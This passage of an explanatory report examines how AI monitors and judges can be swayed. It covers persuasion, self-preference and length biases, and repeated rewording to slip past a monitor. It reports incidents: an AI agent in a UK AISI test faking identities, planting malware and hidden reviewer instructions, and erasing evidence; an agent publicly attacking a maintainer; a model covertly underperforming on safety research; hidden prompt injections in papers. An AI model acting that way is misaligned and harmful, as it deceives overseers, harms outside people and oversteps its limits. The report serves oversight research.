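Comparing the first group with either of the others shows how much detection falls. Each reviewer should see only one kind of explanation, because anyone who spots a crude attempt at persuasion may become more suspicious of everything else. Harmless actions need the same kinds of explanation, so that the researchers can tell whether reviewers have become less willing to flag any action or less able to distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones.

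Such a study needn't be very large. Suppose unaided reviewers catch 70% of harmful actions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 55%, the study would need about 160 decisions on harmful actions in each group. If each reviewer judges 300 actions, six of them harmful, each group needs at least 27 reviewers, and in practice more, because some reviewers are consistently more careful than others. Realistic rates of harm would require far more reviews. If one action in 500 were harmful instead of one in 50, the study would need ten times as many.

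If researchers write the persuasive explanations by hand and find that they barely reduce detection, the explanations may have been weak. A stronger test would let the agent try different explanations on one set of reviewers, learn which ones win approval, and use those on new reviewers.

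## Experiments on what sways AI models used as judges

Researchers can test an AI monitor far more cheaply than a human reviewer. They can have a model judge the same action a thousand times, each time with a different explanation and no memory of the earlier trials. Most of the experiments use models that grade answers. Developers build these graders much as they build monitors.

### How a model becomes a judge

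Developers usually make a judge by sending a general-purpose language model a text that contains instructions and the material to assess. The instructions might describe a scoring scale or a policy on which actions to block. The material might be an essay, or an agent's command together with the user's request. The model continues the text, and ordinary software reads the verdict from the continuation. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, for example, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) told models to act as expert US physicians, score eight answers to a clinical question from 0 to 5 on criteria such as accuracy and completeness, and then rank them.

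A model used as a judge receives its instructions and the text it is judging as one stream of text. It has learned from training which parts to treat as instructions, but it can get this wrong, which is why prompt injection works. Some academics have tried to exploit this by hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their papers.

Databases once had a similar problem. A program might paste a customer's name into a database command, and an attacker could enter a "name" that contained another command. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database never executes the name. Language models have no equally strict separation. Developers put markers around the material and train models to give the developer's instructions priority over anything between the markers. This helps, but the markers are in the same stream of text as the material. The priority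 is also a learned tendency, which can fail on unfamiliar wording.

Even if a judge were perfectly protected from instructions in the material it reviews, persuasion and framing could still influence it, because its verdict has to depend on that material. A monitor would be less accurate if it ignored every statement like "the user asked for this deletion", and useless if it believed them all, so it should check such claims against the user's messages.

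### Length, structure and credentials

AI judges often favour long answers. Ansari and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which AI judges preferred clinical answers written by AI to those written by people. The preference depended more on length and language than on whether the judge could tell who had written the answer. In one test, the judges still gave long answers high scores when the researchers paired those answers with unrelated questions. A monitor with this weakness might rate an action as safer because it came with a long explanation, even if the explanation had little to do with the action.

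Visible structure has a similar effect. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* compared two ways of having a model analyse 758 documents on machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy, either with a single prompt or through a structured series of steps, such as looking for unstated assumptions and arguing against its own conclusions. Judges based on Claude Opus 4.6 scored the structured version 15.6% to 32.0% higher, depending on the field. The advantage was 9.4% to 25.3% for judges based on GPT-5.2 and 7.6% to 26.9% for those based on the open model GLM-5. When judges from two model families chose between the versions without scoring criteria, they chose the structured one 96.2% of the time.

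Of four human experts who did not know which version was which, two preferred the simple version because it was more concrete and more careful with facts, one preferred the structured version for its depth, and one saw no meaningful difference. The AI judges had rated the structured version furthest ahead on bringing out assumptions, but the experts who preferred the simple version thought these assumptions were obvious to anyone in the field.

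Four people are too few to establish what experts in general prefer. The AI judges' near-unanimity isn't strong evidence of quality either, because models from different companies may have learned the same preferences. An agent's explanation with headings, stated assumptions and a list of risks would probably impress many AI monitors, sometimes with good reason. For example, "This assumes that nobody else uses the branch" may be obvious to an engineer, but it gives a monitor something specific to check.

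Cited authority can also affect verdicts. In the experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, crediting the code to a principal security engineer was one of the changes that swayed all eight models. Confident tone is harder to test separately, because changing "this is probably safe" to "this is safe" also makes the claim stronger. A judge may be right to give the second sentence more weight if confident explanations have usually been correct. To measure the effect of tone, researchers would have to change the style while keeping the stated certainty the same.

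### When the judge can't do the checking

Style is likely to matter most when a judge can't assess the substance. Baig, Joren and Benton built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of research proposals in AI safety. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Such researchers have an estimated accuracy of 77%. Leading models scored between about 41%, which is no better than chance, and 60%, the score of Claude Fable 5. With only 92 pairs, the 60% score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so even the best model may have done little better than guessing. A model that can't tell which proposal is better still picks one, and length or structure can easily sway its choice.

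An AI judge can also do well on one generation of AI systems and badly on the next. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to automate scoring for the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents 240 real freelance projects. Human evaluators normally decide whether a client would accept the work. The centre built an AI judge that opens the files in professional software, and set its threshold so that it accepted work from four older agents at the same rate as the human evaluators, 3.3%.

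The judge also assessed two newer models. People accepted 6.25% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the judge accepted 17.9%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 8.33% and 18.8%. The judge accepted about 43 of GPT-5.5's projects and people accepted 15, so the judge must have wrongly accepted at least 28. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, although the 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D model, and today's agents are weak at operating the software this requires.

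The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This makes it useful for tracking progress between models, but it doesn't show that the judge can tell one action from another, as a monitor must. The result also suggests that a monitor's miss rate may change when a company upgrades the agent, even if the monitor stays the same.

### Judges and their own output

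Ansari and colleagues tested whether models favour their own answers. They used 620 questions that US doctors had submitted to a medical AI service. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered every question. Then each model ranked all eight answers, without names and in random order. The main measure compares how different judges rank the same answer:

*self-preference = average place given by the seven other judges − place given by the answer's own model*

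All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. For example, if the other judges put a model's answer in place 4.5 on average and the model itself put it in place 3, its self-preference would be 1.5 places. Moving up 1.22 places means beating 1.22 more of the seven rivals, or winning an extra 17 percentage points of head-to-head comparisons. In a second test, which used simulated consultations instead of single answers, the effect was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

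Because every judge ranks the same answer, a model doesn't score higher on self-preference just for writing better answers. But the measure can't distinguish a preference for familiar writing from agreement with what the answer says. A model that rates one drug as the best treatment will recommend it and later rank that recommendation highly. Telling judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced self-preference, by 0.09 places, so favoring their own name doesn't explain it. Ansari and colleagues also cite work from 2025 in which AI judges gave higher ratings than people did to text that the judges found easy to predict. A model usually finds its own writing easy to predict.

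For oversight, shared opinions are more dangerous than a preference for familiar prose. If the agent and the monitor are copies of the same model, the monitor may approve a harmful deletion because of the same mistake that led the agent to propose it. Using a different model from the same company may not help much. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) examined judges that assess text about images. In nine of 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models, the judge favoured the other model's output. If judges were equally likely to favour or disfavour that output, nine or more favourable results would occur about 7% of the time, so this is suggestive but not conclusive.

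Some of the apparent self-preference comes from poor judging. A model tends to make mistakes on hard questions, and it also struggles to recognise wrong answers to those questions, whoever wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected for this by comparing how judges treated their own answers with how they treated answers from models of similar ability. On a set of mathematics problems, the correction cut measured self-preference by nearly 99% on average. It fell from 54.1% to 20.0% for the largest Qwen2.5 model and disappeared for five of the 11 models. But on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, seven of the 11 still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

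More advanced models seem to be no less biased towards their own work when they act as judges, and are sometimes more biased. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found this in a study of 20 models, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

The research group Epoch AI found a similar preference in realistic work. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* describes the group's November 2026 tests of six recent models on tasks that its own staff do, in which the models preferred their own output to better human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example of the difference in quality from an earlier round. Claude Fable 5.1 designed a chart with too much information to read easily, while a human designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. An AI judge that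 preferred the crowded chart would be making a mistake, whether it recognised its own style or just rewarded detail.

### Discounting a source with a motive

People usually trust a salesperson's recommendation less than a friend's. A monitor has a similar reason to discount an agent's assurances, because the agent may need approval to finish its task. Wu, Liu and colleagues tested whether models make this kind of adjustment in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (October 2025).

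In the first experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated how many more blue than yellow dots a blurred picture contained. They could then revise the estimate after seeing another player's advice or secretly seeing that player's actual answer. Both models moved less towards the other player's number after advice than after secretly seeing the answer, and less when the players were competing than when they shared the reward. But when the researchers had the models reason in writing first, the models moved more than 60% of the way towards that number in three of four cases. People in the original experiment had moved only 34% of the way after advice and 37% after secretly seeing the answer.

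The second experiment used recommendations about money, property and medicine. Four speakers differed in how close they were to the listener, and each could have one of four incentives to recommend the product. The researchers compared the models with a mathematical account of an ideal listener, which assumes that a speaker chooses words to serve a mixture of two interests:

*speaker's aim = λ × listener's benefit + (1 − λ) × speaker's benefit*

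A completely selfless speaker has a λ of 1, and a completely selfish one has a λ of 0. The ideal listener infers how good a product is from the speaker's recommendation, but learns almost nothing from a selfish speaker on commission, who would recommend a bad product as readily as a good one. Wu and colleagues asked each model how trustworthy a speaker was, how much the speaker stood to gain and how good the product was. They then checked how closely the product ratings followed from the other two answers.

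In the third experiment, they replaced the invented speakers with 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos and removed the product names. Sometimes they added a sentence telling the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives. The table gives the correlation with the ideal listener, averaged over different versions of the prompt, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

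| Model | Controlled test | Real adverts | Real adverts with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The added sentence raised the correlation in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, and the increase was statistically significant in eight. But the highest correlation was 0.31, so the ideal listener accounted for about 10% of the variation in that model's ratings, compared with about 83% for GPT-4o in the controlled test.

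The low correlations don't show that the models believed the adverts, because a model that dismissed nearly every product would also get a low correlation. Every channel was also being paid, so incentives probably varied much less than in the controlled test, which by itself would weaken the correlation. Wu and colleagues suggest that extra detail distracted the models, noting that the ideal listener generally matched the models better on the shortest quarter of the transcripts than on the longest. If they are right, a monitor might also judge less well when reading a long record, although these models are old and newer ones may cope better.

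Models trained to reason at length did worse in the controlled test. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini scored about 0.7, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.33. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when the recommendation was addressed to it, but −0.14 when it was advising a user who had received a recommendation. A monitor's task is closer to the second case, since it has to protect someone else.

Adding a sentence about motives takes a designer almost no effort. But these experiments measured how consistent the ratings were, so they can't show whether such a sentence would help a monitor catch more harm or just make it flag more of everything. *Persuasion Attacks Can Decrease Effectiveness of CoT Monitoring* tested monitors directly and found that an agent can talk a monitor into approving actions that the monitor's policy forbids.

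### Checking in teams

A monitor is often only one of several checks, and people in groups tend to leave problems for someone else, a tendency psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in teams of AI agents.

In their main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 of them. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each would already cost $1,445 per patient. The researchers compared how a single agent resolved this conflict with how a team of one manager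 agent and eight coding agents did.

The teams' programs usually caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but no more than about 5 for the two weaker models. On another task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of the same model working alone, or even from tests of a team on a different task.

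Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix this once they found it. They often treated the problem as outside their assigned part of the work. The researchers tried several remedies and estimated how far these three behaviours explained the results.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team | Share explained by testing, discovery and attempted repair |
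|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (could be chance) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead, one of the eight coders, was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole program's safety did not reliably close the gap, and neither did requiring coders to report concerns to the manager. The written specification seems to have worked differently, making the agents more cautious without making them test more.

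Reviewers did not reliably help, which is the most relevant result for monitoring. In some teams, another agent had to approve each coder's part before the coder could mark it as finished. Even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system, the teams did worse than a single agent. A monitor that approves one command at a time has a similar problem, because each command can look acceptable while the sequence does harm.

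The gains in the table are fairly solid, because they come from test patients whose correct diagnosis the researchers knew. The explanation is less certain. A Claude model labelled the agents' behaviour after learning how each run had turned out. It had to support each label with a quotation, but knowing the outcome might have led it to find more neglect in the bad runs. On the news recommender, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. All the agents were Claude models, so other companies' models may behave differently.

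Srinivasan and colleagues also had teams write consulting proposals, some for unethical clients. With Opus 4.1, adding an independent ethics lead raised the proposals' ethics scores above those of a single agent. But an AI judge gave the scores, and it might have rewarded proposals for discussing ethics at greater length even if the plans were no better.

### Fatigue and repeated errors

A model doesn't tire as a person does. If a monitor starts each decision with a fresh input, it will treat the three-hundredth request the same way as the first. This advantage shrinks if the monitor reads a growing record of the session.

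An account can also mislead a person without swaying an AI grader. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an informal example. An automated grader had marked some of the model's solutions as cheating. peralice skimmed the records and at first thought these verdicts were bugs in the grader, because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in the descriptions differed slightly from those in the code, and that the difference mattered.

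But when an AI monitor does make a mistake, other copies of it are likely to make the same one. Suppose two watchers each miss a share *m* of harmful actions, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. Then

*share that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)*

If two watchers each miss 20% of cases and their errors are unrelated, they will both miss the same 4%. With a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 12%. With a correlation of 1, it is 20%, and the second watcher adds nothing. Two copies of one model given the same instructions and the same record will have a correlation close to 1. People share biases too, but two reviewers with different training who work on different projects probably share fewer errors.

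Repeatable errors also affect how much an agent gains by trying again. For example, a monitor might miss 17% of harmful commands, and an agent might have three attempts. If the monitor always gives the same command the same verdict, the agent gains nothing by repeating a blocked command. If the agent rewords the command each time and each version has an independent 17% chance of passing, there is a 43% chance that at least one gets through. Once a wording has worked, it may work again later and at every customer that uses the same monitor, whereas a person who has been fooled once may be harder to fool again.

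Repeatability does help designers. They can run a monitor on thousands of old cases overnight, find a type of action it always misses, and correct every copy at once, which they couldn't do with a team of human reviewers.

### From grading to monitoring

Judges in grading experiments usually compare answers or give a score, while a monitor decides whether one action breaks a policy, so an advantage of 1.22 places among eight answers doesn't translate into a miss rate. The answers may also have been close in quality, so a small bias could change their order. The same bias would matter less for an obviously destructive command.

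Whether a lower flagging threshold can correct a monitor's leniency also depends on which actions the monitor favors. It can help if the monitor is slightly too lenient toward everything its own model family writes. It works poorly if the monitor and the agent misclassify the same harmful actions as safe, because the monitor is then lenient toward exactly those actions.

Most graded answers weren't written to exploit the judge, so the average effect of a bias can understate what an agent could achieve by exploiting it deliberately. Suppose half of all explanations make a harmful action look one unit safer and the other half make it look one unit more harmful. For a monitor with a d′ of 2 and a threshold of 1, the miss rate is 16% without explanations, 50% with the reassuring ones and 2.3% with the others. An experiment using a random mixture would find a miss rate of 26%. An agent that had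 learned which explanations work would use only the reassuring ones, and the monitor would miss 50% of its harmful actions.

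## Reported incidents of reviewers being deceived or pressured

In July 2026 an AI agent spent part of a security test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) trying to get a stranger to approve malicious code. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. People have used similar methods on each other for years.

### The AI Security Institute incident

To measure how well AI models can break into computers, AISI gives agents a simulated company network and a protected piece of data to find. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one such exercise with seven models. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people or organisations, spread across ten of the runs. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment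 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of the most serious run. The instructions mistakenly ruled out the route the designers had intended. After trying methods within the rules and failing, the agent decided to try to get malicious code into an open-source project, believing that a machine on the test network would download it. The project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, had nothing to do with the test.

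The agent opened an account under an invented identity, submitted a change containing hidden malware, and emailed the maintainers posing as a human user. A second invented person vouched for the change. The agent also planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might review the code.

An outside developer ran some of the agent's code on an isolated machine and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. The agent then said it had included the malicious part by accident and rewrote the code's history to remove the evidence, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*. It also planned the timing of further endorsements to make them look like independent feedback. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the supposed correction contained a new version of the malware. A maintainer refused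 the change, but the agent kept pressing until it reached its output limit.

At least some of the invented endorsements arrived after the outside developer's warning, so we can't tell from this case what the maintainers would have done without it, or conclude that such endorsements don't work on experienced maintainers. The developer had tested the code instead of judging the agent's description of it. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

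The incident also can't show whether the agent could have manipulated its own monitor, because AISI had no monitor watching the runs. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in several incidents that summer.

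### What the agent was told and what it believed

AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous requests, to test the limits of what the models could do. According to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*, nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. The faulty instructions made some runs nearly impossible, but in others an agent overstepped even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended.

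In Scientific American, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute offers a simple explanation: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Tricking people is an ordinary part of hacking, so this explains much of the incident and makes it weaker evidence of how an agent would behave when asked to tidy up a code project. It doesn't explain why the agent chose targets outside the exercise.

AISI says it can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. According to iTnews, the agent at one point wrote in its reasoning that it was more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real", but it kept treating the developers as part of the scenario. An agent that mistakes a maintainer for a character in a game is not knowingly deceiving a person, though the maintainer receives the same emails either way.

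Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested how much the belief mattered. They resumed the task in a simulation, just as the agent was about to submit the malicious code. Agents on long tasks work from a summary of what they have done so far, and the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to it, all suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. Even with all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 attempts. But when the researchers stopped and asked it about the attack, about four additions were enough for it to say, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would do harm. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced attacks to three in 25 attempts.

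Anthropic's replays, as Bot Mutiny reports them, suggest that Mythos 5 was easier to deter before the attack than to stop once it was under way. In replays that started early in the run, the model began the attack 83% of the time, but only 13% of the time after Anthropic edited its earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. In replays that started midway through the attack or later, it stopped 2% of the time, and 5% when the record made clear that the developers were real. Anthropic tentatively attributes this to a kind of momentum. That would also fit AISI's result, since AISI's replays began when the agent was already committed to its plan.

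Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the model directly whether the maintainer was real, and examined its arguments. In 90% of its answers, it cited a project file of instructions for AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was a bot, though many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue, that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning, but acknowledge that they had to rely on the model's own words and lacked information about its training.

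This kind of reasoning could mislead a monitor without being aimed at one. If a monitor reads "the maintainer is part of the exercise" and accepts it as true, it has no reason to object. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's conclusion that, in a separate incident, its after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's reasoning justified the action.

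There is some evidence on the other side. The Record reports that a smaller model, assigned only to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning, once refused to continue because the plans involved social engineering. AISI took the refusal as a sign that the reasoning was deceptive, but it is better evidence that a model reading the plans could easily recognise them as harmful. Anthropic also says that the safeguards on its public model, Fable 5, would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

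In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and four of the six other models in 0.3% to 8%. Anthropic's newer models almost never did so, but they also suspected far more often that they were being tested, so the researchers can't say whether the models had improved. AISI is sharing the records with METR, which evaluates AI systems, for an independent review.

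### The volunteer who maintained xz Utils

XZ Utils is a set of file-compression programs included in most versions of the Linux operating system. For years it depended on one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs from public emails how someone took advantage of this.

A contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes in late 2021. The following spring, complaints that work was too slow began appearing on the project's mailing list under two other names. One complainant wrote that nothing would progress until there was a new maintainer. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. The other complainant expressed sympathy and suggested that he hand the project over. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in February and March 2024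 released versions containing a back door, a hidden way into other people's computers.

The two complainants left almost no other trace online, so investigators generally assume they were invented to help Jia Tan, though nobody has proved it. If so, the method resembled the agent's in using an invented contributor with invented supporters.

The differences between Collin's case and AISI's test are more instructive than the similarities. Collin was alone, with no colleague to tell him that the complaints were unreasonable or that the complainants were strangers. The complaints created false urgency, since a slow release of a compression program rarely harms anyone, and they made his caution look like the obstacle. They came over several months from what looked like different people, so they seemed to reflect the opinion of a community. The agent in AISI's test had only days, and its targets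 had a warning from an outsider who had examined the code.

When Collin gave way, he was judging Jia Tan, who had done many months of good work, and not the back door. From then on, Jia Tan didn't need anyone's approval for each change. The equivalent for an AI agent is a standing permission to act without approval for each action.

In April 2024, soon after the discovery of the xz backdoor, the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, reported receiving similar emails. The senders asked for urgent updates without naming a specific flaw, and wanted the foundation to make near-strangers maintainers. The foundation refused. Its council has several members who could compare the messages, but its report also came after the xz case had shown people what to look for.

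An AI agent can also pressure a reviewer after a rejection. Anthropic describes how a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous agent, which then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. This is coercion more than persuasion, and it gives the next maintainer a reason to approve code that is unrelated to the code's safety.

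### Login requests that keep coming

Many companies protect accounts with a second check. After someone enters the password, the account's owner must approve a request on their phone. An attacker who has the password can send these requests again and again.

Uber reported in a September 2022 security update that an attacker had logged in to a contractor's account, probably with a password bought from criminals. The contractor refused the first login approval requests but eventually accepted one. Someone claiming to be the attacker told security researchers that the requests had continued for over an hour, and that the contractor had then received a message, supposedly from Uber's IT staff, with instructions to accept a request to make them stop. Uber's account doesn't include that message.

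The contractor correctly refused several times before approving. Repetition worked because only an approval would stop the requests. If the message was real, it also added urgency, an appeal to authority and an innocent explanation, and it reached the contractor while they were dealing with the problem alone.

Microsoft reported in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (2022) that about 1% of users accept a simple request on the first try. If each request had an independent 1% chance of being accepted, at least one of 100 requests would be accepted 63% of the time. But the figure could also mean that one user in 100 accepts any request and the others never do, in which case repeating the request to one person would gain nothing. The Uber case rules out this second possibility for at least one person, but it doesn't show how steeply the chance of acceptance rises with repeated requests.

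Approval fatigue among users of coding agents has a different cause, since most of the agents' requests are harmless. An agent that rewords a rejected command and asks again is a closer parallel. A limit on blocked commands, like the one in Claude Code, discourages this.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Some researchers who review papers for scientific journals and conferences now hand the job to a chatbot. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia, in *"Positive review only"*, reported finding 17 papers with hidden instructions to AI reviewers. The lead authors belonged to 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions, such as to mention no weaknesses, were one to three sentences long and written in white or tiny text that a person would not notice. *Scientists hide messages in papers to game AI peer review*, a report in Nature later that month, counted 18 such papers.

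A co-author at KAIST, a South Korean university, called the practice of hiding instructions to get favourable reviews inappropriate and said the team would withdraw a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning. KAIST said it had not known about it and would draw up guidelines. The Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey ordered one paper out of circulation while it investigated. The conference's organisers declared the practice misconduct, even though they had forbidden reviewers to write reviews with AI.

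A professor at Waseda University in Tokyo defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers. This is unconvincing where the text is a request for praise. Someone setting a trap would request something harmless and recognisable, such as an unusual word, which would expose the reviewer without helping the author.

None of these reports showed that a hidden instruction had changed a decision. Even the acceptance of a paper containing one is weak evidence, because the paper might have been accepted anyway and its reviewers might not have used AI. Showing an effect would require knowing which reviewers pasted the paper into a chatbot and what the chatbot would have written without the instruction. Experiments can make that comparison. In *Are We There Yet?* (2024), Ye, Pang and colleagues estimated that manipulating 5% of reviews could push 12% of papers out of the top 30%, though their estimate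 is for a hypothetical conference and uses reviews that AI models wrote for the experiment.

The papers show that people will try this even when they only suspect that an AI is reading. It took the authors almost no effort, and a human who read only the chatbot's review would have seen no sign of it.

### Poor work that nobody noticed

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, describes a different kind of failure, in which monitors mostly missed a model underperforming on safety research. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some of this research. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as research on making models more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap.

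This is closer to concealment than to manipulation. Even a fully attentive reviewer who read the record of one failed item would usually have had little evidence of underperformance, because the model failed 84% of the items in the other condition too. At these rates, a failure is only about 1.07 times as likely when the model is underperforming. The difference appears when someone compares many similar tasks. A company would need nearly 500 items in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 16% to 10%, and more if items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

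The invented obstacles are a partial exception. If an agent writes that a file is missing and the watcher believes it when they could have looked, the watcher has made an error of judgement. OpenAI associates the drop in performance with the model's ethical doubts about the work, but did not find the exact cause. Neither the doubts nor the lower scores show that the model was trying to influence a monitor.

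### Which incidents come to light

Case reports can prove that a behavior is possible. Since July 2026, they have shown convincingly that an agent can invent supporters for its own code without a person telling it to. They are much worse at showing how often such behavior happens. AISI's figure was nine of 43 runs, or 21%, but its conditions were unusual and the runs weren't independent. AISI found that one agent had left accounts and instructions online that later agents discovered and used.

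Larger collections of cases are also hard to interpret. Claw Times reports that a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found nearly 700 cases of AI "scheming" in users' posts on the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. The rate rose fivefold in six months. Such a count can rise because agents behave worse, because more people use them, or because more people post about the subject. It also leaves out cases where an agent misled a user who never found out.

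Public reports could greatly understate how often manipulation succeeds if successes are less likely to be reported than failures. Suppose agents try to manipulate reviewers 100 times and succeed in 50. If half of the failures become public but only one in 25 successes does, the public record will contain 25 failures and two successes. A reader would then estimate a success rate of about 7% instead of 50%.

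In the two human cases where the attacker succeeded, the people who had given approval played little part in exposing the deception. Microsoft engineer Andres Freund found the xz back door while investigating why logins on a test machine took half a second longer than usual. Uber's attacker announced the break-in on the company's internal chat. Similar deceptions may go unnoticed if they cause no visible slowdown and the attacker doesn't reveal them.

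A company can miss incidents when it searches its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records for cases in which Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems during tests. The search overlooked a set of records, and Anthropic didn't find a case from January until August. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Software could narrow down those records by looking for internet addresses, but a misleading explanation has no such marker, so finding one requires comparing what the agent wrote with what it did.

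## AI monitors that are not shown the agent's own explanations

A designer can withhold an agent's explanations from its monitor so that the agent can't talk the monitor into a bad decision. Anthropic built Claude Code's auto mode this way. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive sessions in recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode unless someone has changed the setting, so this monitor has replaced the permission prompt for many users.

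### How auto mode checks an action

Auto mode has two layers. The first screens what the agent reads. When the agent opens a file or a web page, a separate check looks for text that seems intended to hijack the agent. If it finds any, it leaves the text in place but adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and go back to what the user asked for.

The second layer is the monitor, which judges what the agent is about to do. It checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project unless a narrow rule already allows them. Auto mode suspends users' broader rules, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the monitor.

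The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which contain the exact commands and their contents. Its instructions are to judge a command by what it would do, however it is worded, and to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A user who asks "Can we fix this?" has not authorised a fix. More than twenty default rules describe actions to block, such as mass deletions and sending internal data outside the company.

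The monitor can judge the effects of some tool calls better than others. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the monitor can read the script in the tool call that wrote it. If the script came with the project, the monitor can't read it, because the agent learned its contents from a tool result, which the monitor doesn't receive.

The agent's words can also reach the monitor through a second agent. Agents often delegate part of a task, and the second agent receives the first agent's instructions as if they were a user's messages. A monitor that saw only the second agent's work would treat everything as authorised by a user. Auto mode therefore checks the instructions when the first agent hands them over, while the monitor can still compare them with what the user wrote. Auto mode checks the second agent's actions again at the end, in case something hijacked that agent along the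 way, but this check only adds a warning to the results.

### Comparing what the monitor reads

Anthropic compared three versions of the monitor's input.

| The monitor reads | Result |
|---|---|
| Tool calls only | Fewest misses, but it blocked actions the user had plainly requested |
| User messages and tool calls | The version Anthropic chose |
| User messages, tool calls, the agent's messages and tool results | Worse performance on real cases of overreach |

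This supports the choice, but it doesn't measure how much the agent's explanations reduced detection. Anthropic published no figures for the two rejected versions. It also removed the agent's messages and the tool results together, so either could have caused the difference. Anthropic suggests two explanations: a shorter record is easier to read, and it contains less of the agent's framing. If the first is right, removing any long and irrelevant text would have helped just as much.

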